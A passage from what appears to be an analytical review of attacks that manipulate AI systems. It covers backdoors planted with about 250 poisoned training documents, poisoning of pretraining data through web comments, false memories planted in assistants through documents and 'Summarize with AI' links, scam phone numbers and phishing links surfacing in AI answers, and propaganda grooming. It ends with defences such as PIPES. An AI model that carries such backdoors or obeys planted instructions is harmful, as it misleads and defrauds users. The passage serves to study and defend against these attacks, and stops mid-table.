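Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia. They also found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain method in the two datasets they checked. Six datasets now include digital fingerprints that let a downloader detect a changed image.

### The 250-document result

Earlier studies had also assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The largest models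 trained on more than 20 times as much text as most of the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the model's input.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

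The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, added during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), made a model comply with harmful requests. The harmful-request backdoor would mainly help a dishonest user who types the trigger, but the gibberish backdoor can harm an honest user. Anthropic points out that someone could put the gibberish trigger on a website to make models useless when they retrieve its pages.

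None of these models learned a false fact or a preference for a product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the result holds "regardless of model size or training data volume". That claim is too broad, because the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

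The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that getting access to the data was always the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Poisoning through comment sections

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the access problem. Their attacker can only post comments, as any visitor to a website can, but uses software to post them on a very large number of sites. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect and has no access to the developer's systems.

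The researchers took 181,857 pages from a December 2025 edition of Common Crawl. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with their own. They then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
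| The page passes general rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | about 0.13% |

Most of the losses after extraction had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Having a language model repeatedly revise the planted comments to get past the filters did not significantly increase the share of pages that passed.

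Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have comment sections. Automated software could easily post that many comments.

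That estimate may be too low. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that accepts posts without an account, and the study could not measure moderation or protection against bots. The planted comments also averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 comments would be enough.

Automated adverts did not give the attacker a way to put text into Common Crawl. The researchers found no text adverts among more than a million advert slots in the dataset, because the adverts load separately from the page.

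Graf and colleagues measured the effect on models by planting text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with the planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training data. They then compared how likely each model was to produce each of two answers that were identical except that the two companies' names were swapped.

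After pretraining, the largest clean model preferred the answer favouring the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time, close to chance. This rose to 63.7% with the smallest amount of planted text and to 71.5% with the largest. Even the smallest amount was substantial, at roughly 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 surviving comments.

Instruction training removed most of the effect. For the largest model and the largest amount of planted text, the gap from a clean model shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. In the smallest model it shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, which makes it harder to filter out, the effect disappeared in the largest model. This gives some reason to doubt that scattered comments could make a finished commercial model favour a brand, although the researchers tested only small models and one recipe for instruction training.

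Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve their training data. In one test, claims that one company was better than another survived paraphrasing in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. Paraphrasing would therefore probably remove most of the gibberish that the 250-document attack relied on but leave many false claims in plain language.

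### False memories about a user

Many assistants keep notes between conversations about things such as a user's job or preferred writing style. The assistant or a separate program writes the notes, and software later retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the model's input. An attack works only if the system saves a false note, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested documents containing text that tells an assistant to save a false fact about its user. For example, a marketing page might make the assistant note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, saving it in only 15 of 200 tests aimed at the assistant's actions. When a separate program managed the assistant's memory, the document planted a false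 memory that changed the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of conversational tests.

The planted instruction has to work only once. After that, it is no longer in the model's input, but it leaves behind a short false statement that looks like something the user said. A filter that checks for instructions will miss this statement because it doesn't contain any.

The effect also depends on the memory software. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna. It added one hostile text to something an agent read during its first task, then gave the agent more tasks. Without tuning, the text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the system. One system sometimes stored the text word for word but retrieved only a summary of facts, which left the text out.

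An agent that acted on the text could record what it had done, creating new entries that supported the original one. The attack weakened when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, because more notes competed for retrieval. In one system it no longer had any later effect, but in another it still changed behaviour in 45% of runs.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants, a practice that Microsoft described in February 2026 and calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

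The user clicks without knowing what the link contains. Anyone who hovers over the button can read the full request in the web address, but few people have a reason to do that.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and they came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Free tools for adding such buttons probably explain much of the spread. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports over 50 companies, apparently a mix-up between companies and requests.

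Microsoft counted attempts to alter an assistant's memory, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour it had seen earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. The count covers only links in email, so it does not measure how common the buttons are on the web.

These buttons are a borderline case of an environment-only attack. The company changes only its own website, but the model receives the company's text as the user's request, so the attack changes q as well as e. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in web pages may still follow the company's text because it appears to come from the user.

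### False statements without instructions

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory attack that contains no instructions. The target was Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops.

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a standard benchmark for answering from long records of past conversations. Given each question and its correct answer, a language model made up a false answer and wrote three short chat exchanges repeating it. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted answer was 15. The attacker did not revise the text or test how well it worked. The 360 false memories were about 1.2% of the stored material, but they reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

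Aegis screens each new memory for planted instructions, passwords and other suspicious content. In its strongest configuration, it caught 83.2% of planted instructions in a standard test set but rejected none of the 360 false memories. The text alone didn't show, for example, that 15 playlists was the wrong number.

The same configuration wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. The 1.5% rate in the paper's abstract is for a simpler version that caught only 62% of the planted instructions.

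Aegis also takes account of provenance, meaning where a memory came from. Leaving out some smaller terms, it ranks each memory by

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust.

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and w_s and w_t are the weights of the two terms. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for material from untrusted channels such as web pages. An untrusted memory therefore outranks one of the user's own if its lead in similarity is greater than

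0.7 × w_t / w_s.

With the default weights, w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, a planted memory needs a lead of 0.175 to outrank genuine evidence. The planted memories used the wording of the questions and led by 0.32, so the ranking did not stop them. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the necessary lead to 0.544.

| Contents of the memory | Weight on trust | Correct answers |
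|---|---|---|
| Genuine conversations only | Default | 85.0% |
| Planted false memories added | None | 30.0% |
| Planted false memories added | Default | 31.7% |
| Planted false memories added | Higher | 47.5% |
| True answers marked as untrusted, nothing planted | None | 85.8% |
| True answers marked as untrusted, nothing planted | Higher | 4.2% |

The higher weight kept most planted memories from ranking first, but it also lowered the ranking of true information from untrusted channels. For instance, an assistant might save a flight time from an airline's website and then be unable to find it. When the true answers came from such channels, the system nearly always replied that it did not know.

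In another test, the untrusted material included many harmless but irrelevant conversations, and the higher weight raised the share of correct answers from 31.7% to 70%. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how much useful information the untrusted material contains.

Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of ranking has no usable setting, because any weight large enough to stop the planted memories would also block genuine outside information. That conclusion is based on the arithmetic and on two settings in one product.

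The attack had two large advantages, although the paper calls it the weakest its author could construct. The language model that wrote the false memories had the exact questions and correct answers. Karunanidhi also wrote the memories into the store in the form of the user's own chats, whereas a real attacker would first have to get an assistant to save them.

### Why these attacks are hard to trace and test for

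Anyone can repeat a search like Rivlin's to see whether it still returns a false number. A poisoned memory is much harder to reproduce, because it exists in only one person's account. Someone else who asks the same question gets a normal answer, and the page that planted the memory may be weeks old.

Most assistants let users read and delete stored memories, but a false preference can look like a real one. Deleting it may not be enough if the agent has since written other notes based on it.

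A trained model has no such list to read, and it usually can't identify the document behind a claim. The attacker may also have deleted the original page. A developer who kept the training data could search it, but would need to know what to look for. Outsiders often can't tell whether a false claim came from training or a web search, which complicates the dispute over Russian propaganda in chatbots.

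Finding the person responsible is harder still. Microsoft could count the companies behind the buttons because the requests promoted those companies' own websites. Investigators have much less evidence for tracing a false claim that names no beneficiary.

A backdoor from training is already in the model when a developer tests it before release. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary tests can still miss it because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. False memories arise later, because the notes in a user's memory, which affect the system's answers, keep changing after release. A developer can measure before release how readily an assistant saves false notes, but cannot check the notes that millions of people's assistants will write later.

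A test with a hostile document can still miss the delayed effect if it stops after the first conversation. Yang and colleagues tuned their hostile text for each memory system. With one system, A-MEM, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 19% of the sessions where it first read the text, but in 44% of later tasks.

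## How manipulated answers harm people

A false answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, so the damage depends partly on how often people check answers first. Rivlin would probably have avoided the fraud if he had compared the fake help line's number with the one on the cruise line's website.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of their visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages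 without one.

Google objected that Pew's method was flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative, as PPC Land (2025) reported. The comparison does have a weakness, because some of the gap in clicks could come from differences in what people searched for. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may need only the answer, while someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website.

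A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had participants install a browser extension for two weeks. It hid AI Overviews from 374 people, chosen at random, and left Google unchanged for 396 others. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. Showing the overview raised the share of these searches that led to no outside click from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no overview. Only overviews at the top of the page had an effect.

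In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks. People who didn't see overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether people check answers. Most searches carry little risk, and neither study looks separately at searches for phone numbers or login pages, where people may be more careful. Browsing records also can't identify the victims of a fake help line, because someone who calls the fake number leaves the same record as someone who got a correct answer if neither opens a page. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) gives a much more alarming figure, that 92% of users accept AI answers without verifying them, but it does not identify the studies behind it.

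### What a single answer leaves out

Before clicking on a search result, a reader can see the website's address, a few words of context, and other results that may disagree. If an airline's supposed help line appears in a PDF on a university's website, the reader can wonder why it is there. An AI answer can repeat the number without that context. It may still cite the PDF, but Pew's figures suggest that few people will open the citation. The typical summary in Pew's data was 67 words long, which leaves little room to explain where each claim came from.

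Genuine advice in an AI answer can make a false detail more convincing. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI Overview that took a scammer's number from planted PDFs and presented it as a key contact, alongside legitimate guidance. The scammers targeted people who wanted to report a fraud, and their numbers appeared in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support. Someone who has just been robbed is in a hurry and expects to be asked about their account on the phone.

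A fake phone number is especially hard to recognize. A fake bank website has the wrong address, and a password manager will usually not offer to fill in the saved password on it. A caller has no such safeguard and has to compare the number with one from a trusted source, such as the back of a bank card.

### Fake support lines

In December 2025, the AI security company Aurascape (2025) described a campaign that directed travellers to fake airline call centres. The scammers had planted their phone numbers on hacked government and university websites and in blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. According to Gizmodo, the numbers appeared in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

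In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published a study of a much larger operation that they called Dark Sourcery. Their system for detecting planted support contacts found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. Globes reports that thousands of new posts appeared every day on government and academic websites and on social media. The scammers disguised phone numbers with unusual characters that got past filters but that AI systems could still read. Removing a post did not always help, because AI systems could still access archived copies.

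NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) describes how someone who wanted to change a flight might get the number of a fake call centre from ChatGPT, Gemini or an AI Overview. The operator offered to make the change, then asked for card details or charged far more than the airline would have. Overcharging is hard to recognise as fraud, because a customer who gets the new ticket may never learn that the airline would have charged less.

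Neither news report names the people behind the call centres or says how many callers lost money. The figure of 374 counts brands that scammers targeted, whether or not a chatbot ever gave out a false phone number for them.

The researchers had trouble finding anyone who would take responsibility. Security teams at most of the affected companies they contacted replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so the problem was not theirs to fix. Google said its vulnerability reporting programme did not cover misleading AI-generated information. OpenAI closed the report because a model's answers vary from one query to the next, which made the results "not reproducible".

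A manipulated answer that appears only some of the time is harder to confirm, but it can still harm many people. Suppose a chatbot gives a fake number in 5% of its answers to a particular question. A reviewer who asks once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if 10,000 customers ask, about 500 will get the fake number.

### Phishing pages and fake shops

For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft, which detects and takes down fraudulent websites, asked models from the GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands. The models named 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand. Another 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

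These were mostly mistakes that an attacker could exploit by registering one of the unused domains and putting a phishing page there. Netcraft counted each domain once no matter how often the models gave it, so its results don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could be sent to the wrong site. If a model gave the right address nine times and a wrong one once, half the domains would be wrong but only a tenth of the answers would be.

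Netcraft found one real attack in a live product. When someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login address, the first link led to a copy of the bank's page on a free Google website.

Netcraft tested four assistants that search the web: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to its report *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), about 49 of their 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link. Malicious links made up 0.28% of all 20,706 links, and Perplexity returned the most of them. In one case, an assistant recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of the department store Kohl's. In another, Copilot's first link was a phishing page imitating Wells Fargo.

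Chatbots seem to do worse with online shops. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands fared worse than large ones, as in Netcraft's first test.

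| Test | Question | What counted as a bad result | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, 2025 | Where to log in | A domain the brand does not own | 34% of distinct domains |
| Netcraft, June 2026 | Where to log in | A malicious link | 1.7% of answers |
| Podqi, reported November 2026 | Where to buy a brand | A shop that impersonates a retailer, revives a defunct one or sells knockoffs | 4% of answers from Gemini, 8% from ChatGPT, 15% from Perplexity |

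Netcraft's two tests measured different things, so the fall from 34% to 1.7% is not evidence of improvement. The first test counted wrong addresses from models that were not searching the web, and the second counted dangerous links from assistants that were searching it. Podqi's rates are higher than Netcraft's partly because its definition includes shops that do deliver a product, even if it is a knockoff.

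Netcraft attributes the malicious links to scammers' use of generative engine optimization (GEO), but its test recorded only which links appeared, not why. A phishing page made for an email scam could also appear in an answer if a search engine indexed it. Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam, while techniques designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. In August 2026, the headline of *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (Antipov, 2026) restated this as GEO doubling the chances of phishing in ChatGPT's answers, but the Fudan result, as Netcraft describes it, is about manipulated content in general.

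The clearest evidence of people being deceived by planted material comes from programmers. Netcraft found a fake service for the Solana cryptocurrency network that sent users' transactions to an attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, using fake accounts with convincing histories. At least five developers copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs that their developers had used AI coding tools, but that doesn't prove an AI assistant suggested the malicious code. Netcraft gives no figure for stolen money.

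### Paid promotion

Paid promotion can also harm people without any theft. On 15 March 2026, Chinese state television exposed the country's trade in generative engine optimization (GEO). It gave the example of a nonexistent wristband that AI assistants recommended after promoters planted material about it.

Promoting something invented, as Liu and colleagues also did with their $14 purchase, shows convincingly that planted text caused the answer, but it cannot measure how many people bought a real product because of planted praise. Planted text evidently still worked after the broadcast, since Doubao cited Liu and colleagues' made-up concept the following month.

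The loss is harder to see than in Rivlin's case. Someone who overpays for a real but mediocre wristband has no bogus charge to dispute, and may be happy with it. The maker of a better wristband loses a sale without knowing it. As with TikTok's feed, measuring the damage requires knowing what would have happened without the planted material, and the assistants' operators are best placed to find out.

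Governments can buy the same service. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* reports that a website for a fake US think tank published about 100 reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. None of the 73 reports published in one two-day span had a named author. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The Guardian described the project as an attempt to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. These figures don't show whether any chatbot changed its answers.

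### The Pravda network

The best-studied propaganda campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. A NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database counts 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, and cites an estimate that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The campaign can work even if few people read the articles, as long as chatbots repeat their claims. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing low-quality material in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it.

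NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, published an audit in March 2025. Its co-author Sadeghi writes that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about one of every three responses. An earlier NewsGuard audit covered Storm-1516, another Russian operation, which ran fake local newspapers such as the "Boston Times". According to Lawfare, ten leading models together repeated the operation's claims 31.75% of the time in July 2024.

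Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported the false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5%.

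Links to the network's websites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot. Only four of these answers used the links to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the sites more credit than they deserve.

The links were concentrated in certain kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers that linked to the Pravda network |
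|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Other narrow claims found on the network's sites | 160 | 20 |
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, rather than successful grooming, explain the links. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of questions, but they appeared where reliable outlets had written little and the chatbot had few other sources. To encounter one, an ordinary user would have to ask a very specific question on a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail.

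They also criticise NewsGuard's audit. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers. Its questions were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and it counted some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. Without the questions and rules, outsiders can't determine how much each of these choices contributed to the 33% figure.

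The study by Alyukov and colleagues is better documented but small. It covers one day, one language and 13 questions, so its 416 answers are much less informative than answers to 416 different questions would be. An informal test later in 2025 had a similar result. UTS (2025) describes trying two of NewsGuard's claims on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

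Grooming and data voids partly overlap as explanations, however. Planted pages are most likely to reach a model through data voids, so an attacker who succeeds through web search would produce exactly the pattern in the table. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Their results are good evidence that the network's content rarely gets into answers on well-covered subjects, but weaker evidence that its operators are not trying or that they fail on obscure subjects.

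Counting links also misses indirect routes. Seventeen of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did so without linking to the network. Those claims could have come from training data, other websites or the model's own errors. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found the network's domains among the sources of Wikipedia articles and in notes that X users attach to posts. If a chatbot takes a claim from such a Wikipedia article, its citation will point to Wikipedia.

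Neither side has shown how the false answers affected anyone. The auditors wrote the questions themselves, and their data include no real users. Alyukov and colleagues add that exaggerating the threat can lower trust in reliable media and helps the people who run Kremlin campaigns, who often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Victims, rates and who is counting

The total loss from a campaign depends on four quantities:

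loss = N × p × a × L

Here N is the number of times people ask a question the campaign targets, p is the share of answers that contain the planted contact or link, a is the share of those answers that lead someone to lose money, and L is the average amount lost. Researchers have measured only p, and only for questions they chose themselves.

The other quantities could change the total greatly. At Netcraft's rate of 1.7%, a million questions about login pages would produce about 17,000 answers with a malicious link. Those answers contain about seven links on average, so many people would click a safe one. If one in 1,000 of those answers led to a loss, there would be 17 victims, and if one in ten did, 1,700. No published figure narrows that range. Netcraft's rate comes from questions about large banks and shops, and it could be higher for a credit union or for a rare request, such as one about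 a cruise line's shuttle desk.

Much of the evidence on fraud comes from companies that sell security services. Netcraft recommends finding and removing fraudulent sites, a service it offers, and Aurascape sells AI security. This gives them a reason to prefer broad definitions and alarming comparisons, such as the claim about one in three users, though it doesn't make their counts wrong. The university researchers had no such product, but they studied clicks and propaganda instead of fraud. Reporters at The Washington Post independently confirmed that chatbots gave out the phone number that fooled Rivlin, but a handful of examples can't show how often this happens.

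Victims are hard to count because the records are in different places. A bank sees a disputed payment but not the search that led to the phone call, while the company that runs the chatbot has a record of its answer but doesn't know what the user did next. The victim may not remember where the phone number came from. AI companies could still estimate N and p by sampling real conversations, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

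## What defences can and cannot do

Defences can act when an attacker places content, when the model adopts it, or when the system acts on it. In Rivlin's case, Google could have kept the scammer's posts out of the search results, the model could have treated the phone number as unreliable, or the system could have limited how the number was used. Some defences work mainly against planted instructions and others mainly against false evidence.

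| Where it acts | Defence | Planted instructions | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Spam enforcement | Stops them if the search engine drops the page | Stops it if the search engine drops the page |
| Adoption | Comparison with prior knowledge or outside evidence | Little effect | Helps where good evidence exists |
| Adoption | Checks that sources are independent | Little effect | Exposes copies and citation chains, but probably not a careful synthetic consensus |
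| Adoption | Checks on who may make a claim | Stops most | Stops claims outside the source's role |
| Action | Separation of commands from data | Stops them from adding actions | Does not stop a false answer |

### Spam enforcement

On 15 May 2026, Google expanded the definition of spam in its search policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". The earlier definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate search systems "into ranking content highly", according to Schwartz in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Automated systems look for violations, and human reviewers can also impose a penalty, which Google calls a manual action.

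Google presented the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) confirms that it added no new rules. The existing rules already banned many of the methods scammers use, including hacked pages, hidden text, expired domains bought for their ranking, and lists of phone numbers with no added value.

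Critics doubt that the rules protect people. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, quotes the search consultant Lily Ray, who told the BBC that users should assume they are "being manipulated" until better systems exist. Ray worries that an AI gives one answer, whereas Google used to offer ten links to compare. Another consultant, Harpreet Chatha, warned that bad medical or legal advice could do real damage. Google and its critics can both be right, because banning fake help lines does not remove them.

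Enforcement is hardest when the planted text is on a reputable site. Google can demote a scammer's own website, but demoting Reddit over one comment would also hide millions of genuine threads. Google's rule against exploiting another site's reputation therefore exempts forums and comment sections. In the European Economic Area, Google does not enforce this rule with manual actions, but may rank the suspect section separately from the rest of the site. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper to show why enforcement at the source is difficult.

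Google's defences show some signs of progress. Its August spam update reportedly targeted mass-produced AI content (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). Lily Ray later found that citations in AI Overviews had fallen by 38% for "best of" lists in which a company ranks itself first (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Of the AI answers that did use such pages, 83% left out the company that had published them. These figures are consistent with stricter enforcement but do not prove that it caused the fall in citations.

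Google's John Mueller said that its systems will eventually catch up with low-effort tactics of this kind (Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). That may deter a company that wants to rank well for years, but a fake call centre can make its money before the systems catch up.

### Prior knowledge and fact-checking

A model can compare a retrieved claim with what it learned in training, without an extra search. Some systems discard a document when the model is highly confident that it is false. This helps on subjects that the training data covers well, but developers gave models web access partly because training data goes out of date. A model that relies too heavily on its training will reject a true report that a company has changed its phone number.

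Prior knowledge does not help a model with a subject that is new to it. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tests this with large collections of articles about invented worlds. Some articles contain made-up statistics and quotations, while others contain the evidence needed to refute them. The paper attributes the agents' failures to poor searching and comparison of sources, because the necessary information was available, and it compares the agents with people to confirm this.

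In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that agents should therefore check facts as journalists do, by looking for other evidence and investigating the source. Schlichtkrull tested this by giving 19 models 60 misleading documents on subjects such as finance, health and charities, and having them decide whether to include each one in a summary for a user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. That fell to about 39% when the prompt also contained a sentence refuting the document, to 15% when it contained a critical assessment of the source, and to 5% when it contained both.

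Information about the source helped more than a direct refutation, which is a good argument for tracking provenance. But Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and assessments, so the test shows only that models can use a correct fact-check, not whether they can produce one. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated systems judge only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. Because all 60 documents were attacks, the results also do not show how often a mistaken warning would make a model drop a genuine source.

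### Whether sources are independent

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) call the origin of a piece of information its evidence root, so three websites that reprint one press release share a root. They built a judge, a language model that checks, in order, whether an answer's main claim has a citation, whether at least two sources support it, whether those sources have different roots, and how the answer handles any disagreement between them.

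In a study of 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant, all of which had passed a correctness test, 85 (33.2%) cited sources that were not independent of each other. Nobody had attacked these searches, so ordinary copying on the web is enough to create false agreement among sources.

Such a check can take fairly little compute. A small model that the researchers trained gave exactly the right verdict in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, using about 2,100 tokens per judgement. The most accurate model reached 86.6% but used about 13,400 tokens. More reasoning sometimes made a model worse. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11.3 percentage points lower at high reasoning effort than at medium.

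This kind of judge should be able to expose a citation chain, in which a review and a forum post both rely on the same forged authority. A synthetic consensus is harder to expose because the judge is given each page's text, address, date and authority level, but not who paid for it. It would probably count three differently worded articles on three websites as three roots, even if one promoter wrote them all. Zhao and colleagues also point out that their method measures how well the sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true.

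### PIPES and the authority to make a claim

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) presents a defence that checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim. The idea resembles the rule that Louck and colleagues proposed for software catalogues, but PIPES also covers emails, files and web pages.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform supplies the ratings, and each restaurant writes its own descriptive tags. A restaurant rated 3.9 claims in a tag that its platform rating is 4.9. The tag contains no instructions, and a guardrail that reviews only the agent's actions would allow the purchase because it appears reasonable. PIPES removes the tag because a restaurant's tags are not a proper source of platform ratings, whether or not the claim is true.

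The design assumes that the attacker controls only one part of what a tool returns, such as a product tag or a single email. It also assumes that software can reliably tell who controls each part, and that someone has described what each part should contain. PIPES then works as follows:

1. Software divides the tool's response into parts, each with a single source.
2. In structured data such as a restaurant listing, a program checks numbers and other fixed formats and treats them as trusted. A language model compares the free text with a description of what that field may contain.
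3. For open-ended content such as email, the model also reads up to 12 earlier messages from the agent's work. If the agent opened an inbox to find a GitHub login code, the model expects a code from GitHub.
4. The model flags any part that goes beyond its expected role or contradicts a more trusted source. A low level of trust is not enough by itself.
5. The operator decides whether to remove the flagged part, add a warning, block the whole response or ask a person. In the experiments, the software removed it.

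The researchers tested PIPES on deliveries, in-store services, travel bookings, shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. An attacking model had up to ten attempts at each case and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The table gives unweighted averages over the six sets of tasks.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemma 4 31B | Attack success, GPT-5.6 Luna | Performance without attacks, Gemma |
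|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 21.6% | 90.6% |
| Review of each action | 21.0% | 14.8% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor, which removes planted instructions | 33.7% | 10.7% | 91.2% |
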